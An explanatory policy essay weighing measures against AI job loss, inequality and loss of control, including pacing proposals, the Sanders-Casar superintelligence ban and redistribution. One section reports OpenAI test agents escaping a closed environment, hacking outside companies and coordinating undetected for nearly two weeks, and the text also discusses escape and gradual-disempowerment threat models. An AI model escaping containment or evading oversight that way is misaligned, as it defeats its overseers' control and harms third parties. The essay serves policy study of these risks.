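# Managing the AI risks of job loss, inequality and loss of control together

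## The three risks and what it means to manage them together

Artificial intelligence (AI) presents governments with three large risks. It may take over paid work and leave people without jobs, shift income and wealth towards the fairly small number of people who own the technology, and lead to systems that people cannot direct or switch off. A measure against one of these risks can easily affect the other two. For example, a rule that delays the most powerful models might protect some jobs for a while, or it might leave only the few companies rich enough to comply in the market. Whether one set of policies can reduce all three risks depends partly on AI and partly on how many goals a government can pursue with the tools it has, which is an old question in economics.

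### What the three risks are

Job displacement is the loss of existing work, or of hiring that would have happened, because AI does the tasks. Lost hiring is harder to see than layoffs because the jobs are never advertised. Meta, for example, laid off 8,000 employees in May 2026 and cited a pivot to AI, according to *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report on AI and work by the Washington think tank Brookings. Critics of such announcements suspect "AI washing", in which a firm blames AI for cuts that correct earlier over-hiring. The report finds no consensus so far on AI's job effects, because tariffs, oil prices and consumer confidence also affect hiring.

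Inequality here means the gap in income and wealth between people. AI can widen it by lowering the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. If software does more of the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the software, and far fewer people own much capital than can work. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, had a fortune of about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today. As Amodei points out, most of AI's economic effect has yet to arrive, so the comparison shows how concentrated wealth already is but is little evidence of AI's own contribution.

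Power is concentrated when a small group controls AI, wealth or government and others cannot check that control. This differs from income inequality, though people often confuse the two. A state could tax AI profits heavily and pay everyone a comfortable income while a handful of executives, or one president, decided what the most capable systems did. The July 2026 Windows on Theory essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* counts a future under a small unelected group as bad even if people are materially well off. Extreme wealth is one route to that outcome. A government could also bring it about by using AI systems against its opponents, because those systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign.

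Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats its sudden and gradual forms as separate risks. In the sudden form, which is more familiar, a capable system escapes its operators. In the gradual form, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, institutions stop depending on people because AI does the work that once gave people influence.

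Nobody can measure how close either form is, and the best current evidence is about how fast AI is improving. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI's own help with the research accounts for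 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That help is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. Capability is commonly treated as the product of the computing power spent on training and the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that these two inputs matter equally. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Faster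 research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and after allowing for this she estimates that about ten times the labour is needed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

METR's estimate has limited implications because it covers only one company and tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's researchers described only "signs of life" of AI contributing autonomously to the most important parts of training, and METR did not find AI improving itself without people.

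Fast progress also doesn't mean that humans have lost control of AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, though it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the doubling is real, people have less time to find a model's faults before a more capable one replaces it.

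### Shared causes, and how one risk feeds another

Competition worsens all three risks. An AI company that spends an extra half-year testing a model loses ground to one that does not. Amodei argues that the same holds between countries, since authoritarian states would keep developing AI even if every company in the democracies stopped. The trap, as he calls it, is that AI is worth so much, trillions of dollars a year, that societies find it very hard to restrain. Employers face competitive pressure too. They can use AI to do the same work with fewer people, or more work with the same people, and Amodei expects both to happen. If an established firm holds back, he thinks startups with few staff may take its place.

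Rapid AI progress strains both labour markets and governments. By Amodei's account, AI went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers within about two years, and labour markets do not adjust that fast. He grants that speed alone would not stop employment from eventually recovering, but it would make the transition unusually painful. Governments also adapt slowly and unevenly. Windows on Theory observes that in the United States the legislature and the courts have been much slower than the executive to take up AI, which weakens the two branches that are supposed to check the executive.

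The deepest cause the three risks share is that AI can substitute for human labour in general. About 250 years ago 90% of Americans lived on farms, and when machines took over farming, people moved to factories, where there was work the machines could not do. Amodei doubts this will happen again, because entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for much the same general abilities. A system that can do one can probably do the others, along with many of the new jobs that would normally appear. Such substitution displaces workers and moves income to owners. It also weakens a protection for democracy, which Amodei holds rests in the end on the economy's need for the population as a whole. METR was measuring the same substitution in the work of AI researchers, where it speeds up the development of frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. The process that threatens an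 office worker's job therefore also accelerates AI itself.

Many economists are sceptical of the bleaker versions of this. A standard reply, based on comparative advantage, is that even if AI were better at everything, people could still specialise where their disadvantage was smallest, and trade. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile, and that wages might be very low even if trade continued. Neither side can settle the matter yet. But the three risks share a cause only to the extent that AI replaces people. If AI mostly made workers more productive, jobs and wages might hold up while the risk of losing control stayed the same.

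The risks also make one another worse. Chin gives mass unemployment as an example of a first-order effect, with political instability as its second-order effect. Amodei is similarly concerned that job loss and concentrated wealth may force societies to deal with every other danger amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. Careful safety policy needs patience and some trust in institutions, and angry electorates have little of either. Amodei also thinks a backlash against AI might be a corrective, but that much of it is currently directed at less important issues, such as data centres' water use. According to Windows on Theory, democratic governments will probably respond if AI hurts most voters, and their policies will probably be better if they work out the response beforehand.

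If Amodei is right, concentrated wealth also makes safety rules harder to pass. Data centres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which he argues ties the government's interests to those of the large technology companies. As a result, he says, the companies are reluctant to criticise the government, and the government supports what he calls extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI.

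All of this is a case for handling the risks together. It does not establish that handling one leaves the others alone, and near the end of his essay Amodei warns of the opposite, writing that "mitigating some of them risks making others worse". The pairs he names are these. Taking time to build AI carefully, so that it does not threaten people of its own accord, conflicts with the need of democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. The AI tools that democracies need against those states could, if taken too far, turn inward and create tyranny at home. Terrorists could use AI-assisted biology to kill millions, but an overreaction to that danger could lead to a surveillance state. He then adds the economic effects, though they belong to a different kind of problem, since they make the other dangers harder to face without being the price of solving any of them. So the January statement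 supports a conflict between safety and geopolitical strength, and between security and liberty. It does not show that protecting people from loss of control costs jobs, or the reverse. (He also called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable"; eight months later he was calling for a slowdown.)

Windows on Theory describes a tension between control and distribution. The risk of misuse or runaway systems is a reason to restrict the strongest models to trusted users, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely, so that the press, the courts and ordinary citizens have them too. A restriction that reduces the first risk can therefore worsen the second. The essay still allows for restrictions, but argues that they should be narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

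### The instruments

A policy instrument is anything a government can adjust, such as a tax, a licence or a transfer. The instruments available for AI fall into roughly six classes. Brookings uses the terms brakes, steers, buffers and shifts for labour policies, and these terms cover four of the classes.

| Class | What the government adjusts | Brookings' term | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | How soon, or with how much computing power, developers may build more capable models | – | Loss of control |
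| Limits on release | Who may use a finished model | – | Loss of control, misuse |
| Brakes on adoption | Where employers may put AI in place of people | Brakes | Job displacement |
| Steering of technology | What developers and employers use AI for | Steers | Job displacement, labour share |
| Income support | What people live on after losing work | Buffers | Inequality |
| Taxes and ownership | Who receives the proceeds of AI | Shifts | Inequality, concentration of power |

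Limits on training include pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting development, and export controls on chips, which limit what a rival country can train. Limits on release let a developer build a model but restrict who can have access to it. The strictest would forbid open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Brakes apply much later, when AI is deployed. In 2025 Illinois passed laws against replacing community college teachers or mental health professionals with AI, and a politically mixed group of states has followed California's 2024 law requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions such as health insurance benefits. Laws like these give the people in those jobs more time, but they don't directly affect what AI laboratories train next. Brookings intends such brakes to slow job automation without discouraging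 AI use in general.

Steers are meant to change the direction of the technology or people's careers. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable, and governments could favour them through procurement and the tax code. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers with AI, or withholding subsidies from them. Steers can also encourage workers to move into nursing or the building trades, which are short of people and less exposed to automation.

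Buffers soften the loss once it has happened. Unemployment insurance is the oldest example, and newer proposals include wage insurance and a legal right to retraining. A negative income tax, which pays people on low incomes an amount that shrinks as their earnings rise, would also belong here. Shifts go further and change what people depend on paid work for. Brookings counts as shifts both public wealth funds that would give citizens a share in AI's profits and a shorter working week. The shorter week is neither a tax nor a form of ownership, so the fit with the six classes is loose.

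Some instruments belong in two classes. Bill Gates proposed a robot tax almost a decade ago, both to slow automation and to raise money for retraining. Amodei expects taxes and philanthropy to help with both job displacement and concentrated economic power. Such overlap is normal in economic policy, and it makes the accounting harder.

### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who ran his country's Central Planning Bureau after the Second World War, treated economic policy as a system of equations. A forecaster takes tax rates and spending as given and solves for employment, while Tinbergen's policymaker starts with the employment she wants and solves for the tax rates and spending that would produce it. Such a system generally has a solution only if there are at least as many unknowns as equations, so Tinbergen's rule says that a government needs at least as many independent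 instruments as it has fixed targets. With one instrument and two targets, it can hit either target, but it can hit both only by luck. Instruments are independent if none of them merely reproduces, on a larger or smaller scale, what the others already do.

An invented example shows what this buys. Suppose that one unit of slower training cuts control risk by 2 and raises inequality by 1, perhaps because it shields the leading companies from new rivals. One unit of transfers to poorer households cuts inequality by 2 and does nothing about control. Writing s for the amount of slowing and t for the amount of transfers:

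change in control risk = −2s

change in inequality = s − 2t

Slowing alone lowers control risk but raises inequality. One unit each of s and t cuts control risk by 2 and inequality by 1, and both risks fall under any package in which t is more than half of s. A government that wanted both to fall by exactly 1 would choose s = 0.5 and t = 0.75. So if a safety measure is found to raise inequality, that alone is a reason to look for a second measure before giving up the first.

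The example has only two targets, but the definitions above give at least four: jobs, incomes, control and power. Jobs and incomes are separate targets because a transfer replaces some of a lost wage without bringing back the job. If slower training also raised concentration of power by 1, and transfers didn't affect it, no mix of the two policies would reduce it, and the government would need a third instrument that acted on power directly.

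Limited resources can defeat the package even when there are enough instruments for the targets. Suppose the government has enough money and political capital for only one unit of policy, so slowing (s) and transfers (t) cannot add up to more than 1. Splitting it evenly still improves both targets, by 1 for control and 0.5 for inequality. But every further tenth of a unit moved from transfers to slowing gains 0.2 on control and loses 0.3 on inequality, and once slowing takes more than two-thirds of the budget, inequality is worse than if the government had done nothing. This is a trade-off in the full sense, where an instrument that reduces one risk increases another or uses up resources needed to reduce it.

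Time is similarly scarce. A limit on training could start slowing AI development within months of becoming law, while a public wealth fund might take years to pay out a meaningful amount. In between, people would bear the slowdown's costs without compensation. Political support may also fail for only half of the package. If a government starts with the even split and a later legislature cancels the transfers but keeps the slowdown, inequality ends up half a unit higher than at the start. For this reason, Brookings makes durability a test of good policy, and points to Social Security and Medicare as bargains that outlasted the governments that made them.

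The last way to fail is to use instruments that look separate but aren't. A licensing scheme that cut control risk by 4 and raised inequality by 2 would have the same effect as two units of slower training, so adding it would still leave the government with effectively one instrument for two targets. Partial dependence is probably more common. Suppose a tax on AI companies' profits pays for the transfers, and each unit of slowing shrinks those profits enough to remove half a unit of transfers. One unit of slowing with one planned unit of transfers then leaves inequality unchanged, and the government must either find the money elsewhere or slow AI less than it wanted.

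## The case for slowing frontier AI to reduce all three risks

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. In the same passage, they asked both whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". If the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose one.

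The laboratories kept training. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez quoted the passage to support a bill against building new AI data centres. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) also cites a later appeal by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, which called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

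### Why speed would matter for all three

People who want to slow AI down argue that each risk arises because AI improves faster than people and institutions can adapt to it.

Slowing down could reduce the risk of loss of control by allowing more time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways researchers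 can learn from, so researchers could now make use of the extra time.

Workers adjust by retiring, retraining and choosing different careers when young, all of which take years. Take an invented occupation in which 4% of workers leave each year of their own accord, and suppose AI will eventually remove 40% of the jobs. If that takes twelve years, ordinary departures shrink the workforce by about 39%, and employers need hardly lay anyone off. If it takes three years, departures cover less than 12%, and more than a quarter of the original workforce is laid off. Slowing doesn't save the jobs. The occupation ends up 40% smaller either way, and young people who would have entered it have to find something else, though in the slow case they get more warning. (Limits on frontier models might not slow employers at all, since firms could go on adopting the models they already have.)

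Legislatures are slower still. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. Sanders made a similar complaint in a release from his office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which said Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. The slowness of legislatures is most of the argument for slowing AI to reduce inequality. Slower AI doesn't by itself give anybody a share of the profits, but a legislature that used the extra time might be able to pass taxes and transfers before the people who would pay them become too powerful to tax.

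Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that safety measures alone would not be enough. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he notes that developers can train a model to refuse to help build a bomb. But job losses and concentrated power result from customers using the systems in permitted ways, so even a perfectly safe model would cause them. Competition also pushes people to hand over decisions to AI. A chief executive whose rivals take fast, good advice from AI has to use it too, and eventually he does little more than approve what it recommends.

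Aguirre thinks humanity might adapt to all this, "but only with much more time". He argues mainly from game theory and analogy, so his case depends on how well the analogies hold. But if he is right that ordinary, permitted use does much of the damage, then safety testing addresses only one of the three risks, and more time is one of the few things that could help with all three.

### How Amodei changed his mind

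In January Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on, but by September he wanted one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) records an early step in this change. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

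Amodei's June essay came with two proposals, a bill on testing frontier models and a policy framework for job displacement. Anthropic intended to back them with substantial money. Until then the company had mostly asked for transparency, and supported laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures, because Amodei thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

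The pairing gives control and jobs a policy instrument each, as Tinbergen's rule recommends. Because the testing bill sets no speed limit, a model that passed could go on sale at once and replace as many workers as employers liked, which is a good reason to have a separate policy for jobs. The essay also covers concentration of power, including in the state. Saanya Ojha's *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* lists limits on domestic autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protections and safeguards on government use of AI among the essay's suggestions.

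On 21 July OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had got out of a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. More than 1,000 agents had exchanged messages and coordinated, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a release from Sanders' office.

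A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and nearly half worked at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues for starting early because a slowdown takes cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, which they cannot arrange at the last minute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sees being able to slow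 down as compatible with building more. In a long list of recommendations responding to the statement, it calls for the United States and China to prepare ways of verifying each other's compliance, and for Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America.

In September Amodei dropped the condition and called for slowing down now. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thinks that if this continues unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, which supports his claim of acceleration, at least for one company and for tasks with clear answers.

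His other reason is the OpenAI incident. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he believes that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice for days what its agents are doing, but much weaker evidence for his forecast of six to twelve months.

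Neither reason concerns jobs. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks and says that society needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology, but he changed his mind because of the prospect of losing control. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he keeps part of his January position, still calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

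### What pacing would require

Amodei's version of pacing makes companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. The September essay sets out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
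2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The November essay turns these steps into an outline for US legislation with five principles. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the wording. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal use if the risk to the public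 was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. A developer normally uses its best model to help build the next one right away, so each gain speeds up the one after it, and the wait would delay every round of this cycle. The fifth principle is pacing, under which the government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

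Amodei wants such a law to be a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. That is between a sixth and a third of the "year or two" Amodei hopes for. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and by the same calculation this would delay superintelligence by 37 days if the whole industry followed it. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project built the forecasting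 model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He thinks Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run gains two or three days.

These estimates come from one model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them, and Lifland calls his own highly uncertain. They also cover only the waiting period. An agency that used its power to lengthen the wait, or blocked a model outright under the fifth principle, could achieve far more. But as it stands, the only part of the plan with numerical estimates falls well short of its author's aim.

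Some who agree with Amodei about the danger think he should stop rather than slow down. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

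### Prohibition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or is capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could more easily argue that such systems already exist.

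The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice that, so the pause would cover the same class of model as the 2023 letter. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill sets no fixed end date, so if Congress were slow to fund the department, the pause would last longer without a vote to extend it.

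After the pause, companies building advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities and work with the State Department towards an international ban. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

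The most disputed part of the bill covers "precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people, hacking into computers and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the frontier models now in use because of what they might lead to, rather than any harm they have done.

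Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. The bill would spare narrower systems, but that doesn't answer Reason's objection about frontier ones. A supporter could reply that the effect on frontier systems is intended. If current systems already have the traits that lead to superintelligence, a law that waits for actual harm may come too late. Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards. They say that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

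Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. This would be close to Amodei's fourth principle, though Amodei wants to wait rather than impose a ban.

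Aguirre also proposes a prohibition, but he defines it by the kind of system. He would bar AGI and superintelligence through hard limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run models. Developers of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy would face much stricter liability. Companies could still build AI that lacks one of the three, such as a very capable but narrow tool for designing drugs. His proposal is more closely connected to jobs than the Sanders-Casar bill, because systems with all three traits can most easily replace a worker outright. The sponsors' summary of their bill lists no measure for jobs or incomes.

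### Who would set the limits

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that AI needs slowing but objects to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, deciding how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The proposals would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

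Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and evaluators doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's fraudulent accounts.

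The November essay, published after Karpf's criticism, answers part of it. Under its proposal, evaluators would have legal backing, the government could block a model regardless of its developer's view, and states could set stricter rules. METR's work at Anthropic so far supports both sides. METR said publicly that the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. A law could take that decision away from the company, but it would not by itself close the gap in pay, and large companies might still shape the rules in their favor.

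Prohibition raises the opposite worry, that the state would hold too much power. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing, with grave consequences for innovation, national security and free speech. R Street, a free-market think tank, particularly objects to the open-ended pause and the prison sentences. Casar defends the bill by arguing that other industries don't get to set their own safety rules based on their own tolerance for risk.

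R Street's concern is more justified for some parts of the bill than for others. A good AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 of them for about a month. Few organisations have that many chips, and inspectors could monitor those organisations without looking at anyone else's computers. The ban on precursor traits is much harder to confine to a few organisations because it covers possession. It could apply to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits, and finding those people would take the kind of surveillance R Street fears. The department would also give the executive branch a say over every advanced model in the country, and the bill's board of experts could only give advice.

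R Street also sees a contradiction in Sanders' programme. He has proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the frontier AI companies, and that a sovereign wealth fund spread the benefits of AI. Restricting those companies would leave less to share. That is a fair point about the budget, but if the restrictions work, they also reduce the need for the money, because AI that companies never build doesn't displace anyone or enrich its owners. The programme runs into serious trouble if existing models keep displacing workers while the ban holds down the profits meant to support them.

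## The case for fast growth with redistribution

The opposite approach is to let companies build AI as fast as they can and use some of the proceeds to compensate the people who lose out. Growth leaves more to share, so each year of delay reduces income, and it may lead to deaths if it holds up medical research. Past technologies destroyed jobs but also created new ones. Companies have their own reasons to keep AI under control, since few customers want a product that ignores instructions. If these arguments are right, a slowdown gives up a great deal to prevent harms that money can repair or that companies will prevent anyway.

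Supporters of fast growth disagree about how much help workers will need. R Street Institute's *New Technology, Same Anxieties*, from June 2026, recommends removing regulations that keep workers from changing jobs, rather than spending more on workers. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April, proposes new taxes, automatic support for displaced workers and a public fund that owns shares. President Donald Trump, his adviser David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson are closer to R Street because they would leave most decisions to companies. But in September, when they rejected a slowdown, they talked about safety, growth and China rather than jobs. Trump also likes the idea of the public owning part of the AI companies, so the two camps overlap.

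### How much growth adds

The US economy normally grows at about 2% a year. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could sustain growth of 10% to 20%, although he now wants a slowdown. After ten years, output would be 1.22 times today's at 2% growth and 2.59 times today's at 10%. A government that transfers a fifth of output would therefore hand out the equivalent of 24% of today's economy in the slow case and 52% in the fast one.

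Faster growth also benefits the people who pay for the transfer. At 2% growth, the four-fifths of the economy left after the transfer equals 98% of today's economy, so a new transfer of this size leaves everyone else with slightly less than they have now. At 10%, the remainder is more than twice today's economy, so everyone could be richer.

AI would probably also change who earns the income. Suppose wages are 60% of output today and would stay there under slow growth, while under fast growth AI would do most of the work and wages would fall to 20% of output. In this example, owners of capital pay for the whole transfer, and workers receive all of it.

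| In ten years (today's output = 100) | 2% growth, 60% labour share | 10% growth, 20% labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 122 | 259 |
| Wages | 73 | 52 |
| Owners' income before the transfer | 49 | 207 |
| Transfer of a fifth of output | 24 | 52 |
| Workers' wages plus transfer | 98 | 104 |
| Owners' income after the transfer | 24 | 156 |

In this example, the fast economy is more than twice as large as the slow one, but its workers are only about 6% better off, while its owners keep over six times as much. The transfer takes half of owners' income in the slow economy but only a quarter in the fast one. If it took half in both, workers in the fast economy would have 156. With no transfer, they would have 52, less than the 60 they earn today. Fast growth lets a government do far more for workers, but it also makes them depend on the government to do it.

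### What delay costs

Delaying the jump from 2% to 10% growth by a year would lower output by about 7% in every later year for as long as the fast growth lasts. By the tenth year, the loss would equal 19% of today's economy. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period might add four months of delay. That would lower output by about 2.5%, assuming that superintelligence sets off the faster growth.

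Delay could also lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI research produced treatments that prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. Nobody knows the right fraction, but one in a hundred looks low if, as Amodei thinks, AI could compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade.

This argument is strongest against a long halt to all AI, which few people propose. Aguirre and Casar would both exempt narrower systems, such as tools for designing drugs. Clinical trials also take years, however good the model is. The lives lost to delay have to be weighed against the lives a slowdown might save by preventing a catastrophe, a tradeoff that the economist Charles Jones has modelled.

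### Will workers find new work?

R Street found no widespread disruption of the labour market by June. AI has raised employment and wages in some cases where it complements workers. Where it can do the task itself, there is evidence of some displacement, including fewer openings for entry-level workers. R Street expects substantial automation in some occupations and wants governments to make it easier for workers to leave them.

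Its main target is occupational licensing, the rules that require people to complete set training and pass an exam before entering a trade. This matters because nursing and many of the building trades, which are short of people, require licences. Looser rules would get displaced workers into these jobs sooner, but would weaken whatever protection the licences give patients and customers. They would also cost the government almost nothing, unlike most measures for displaced workers.

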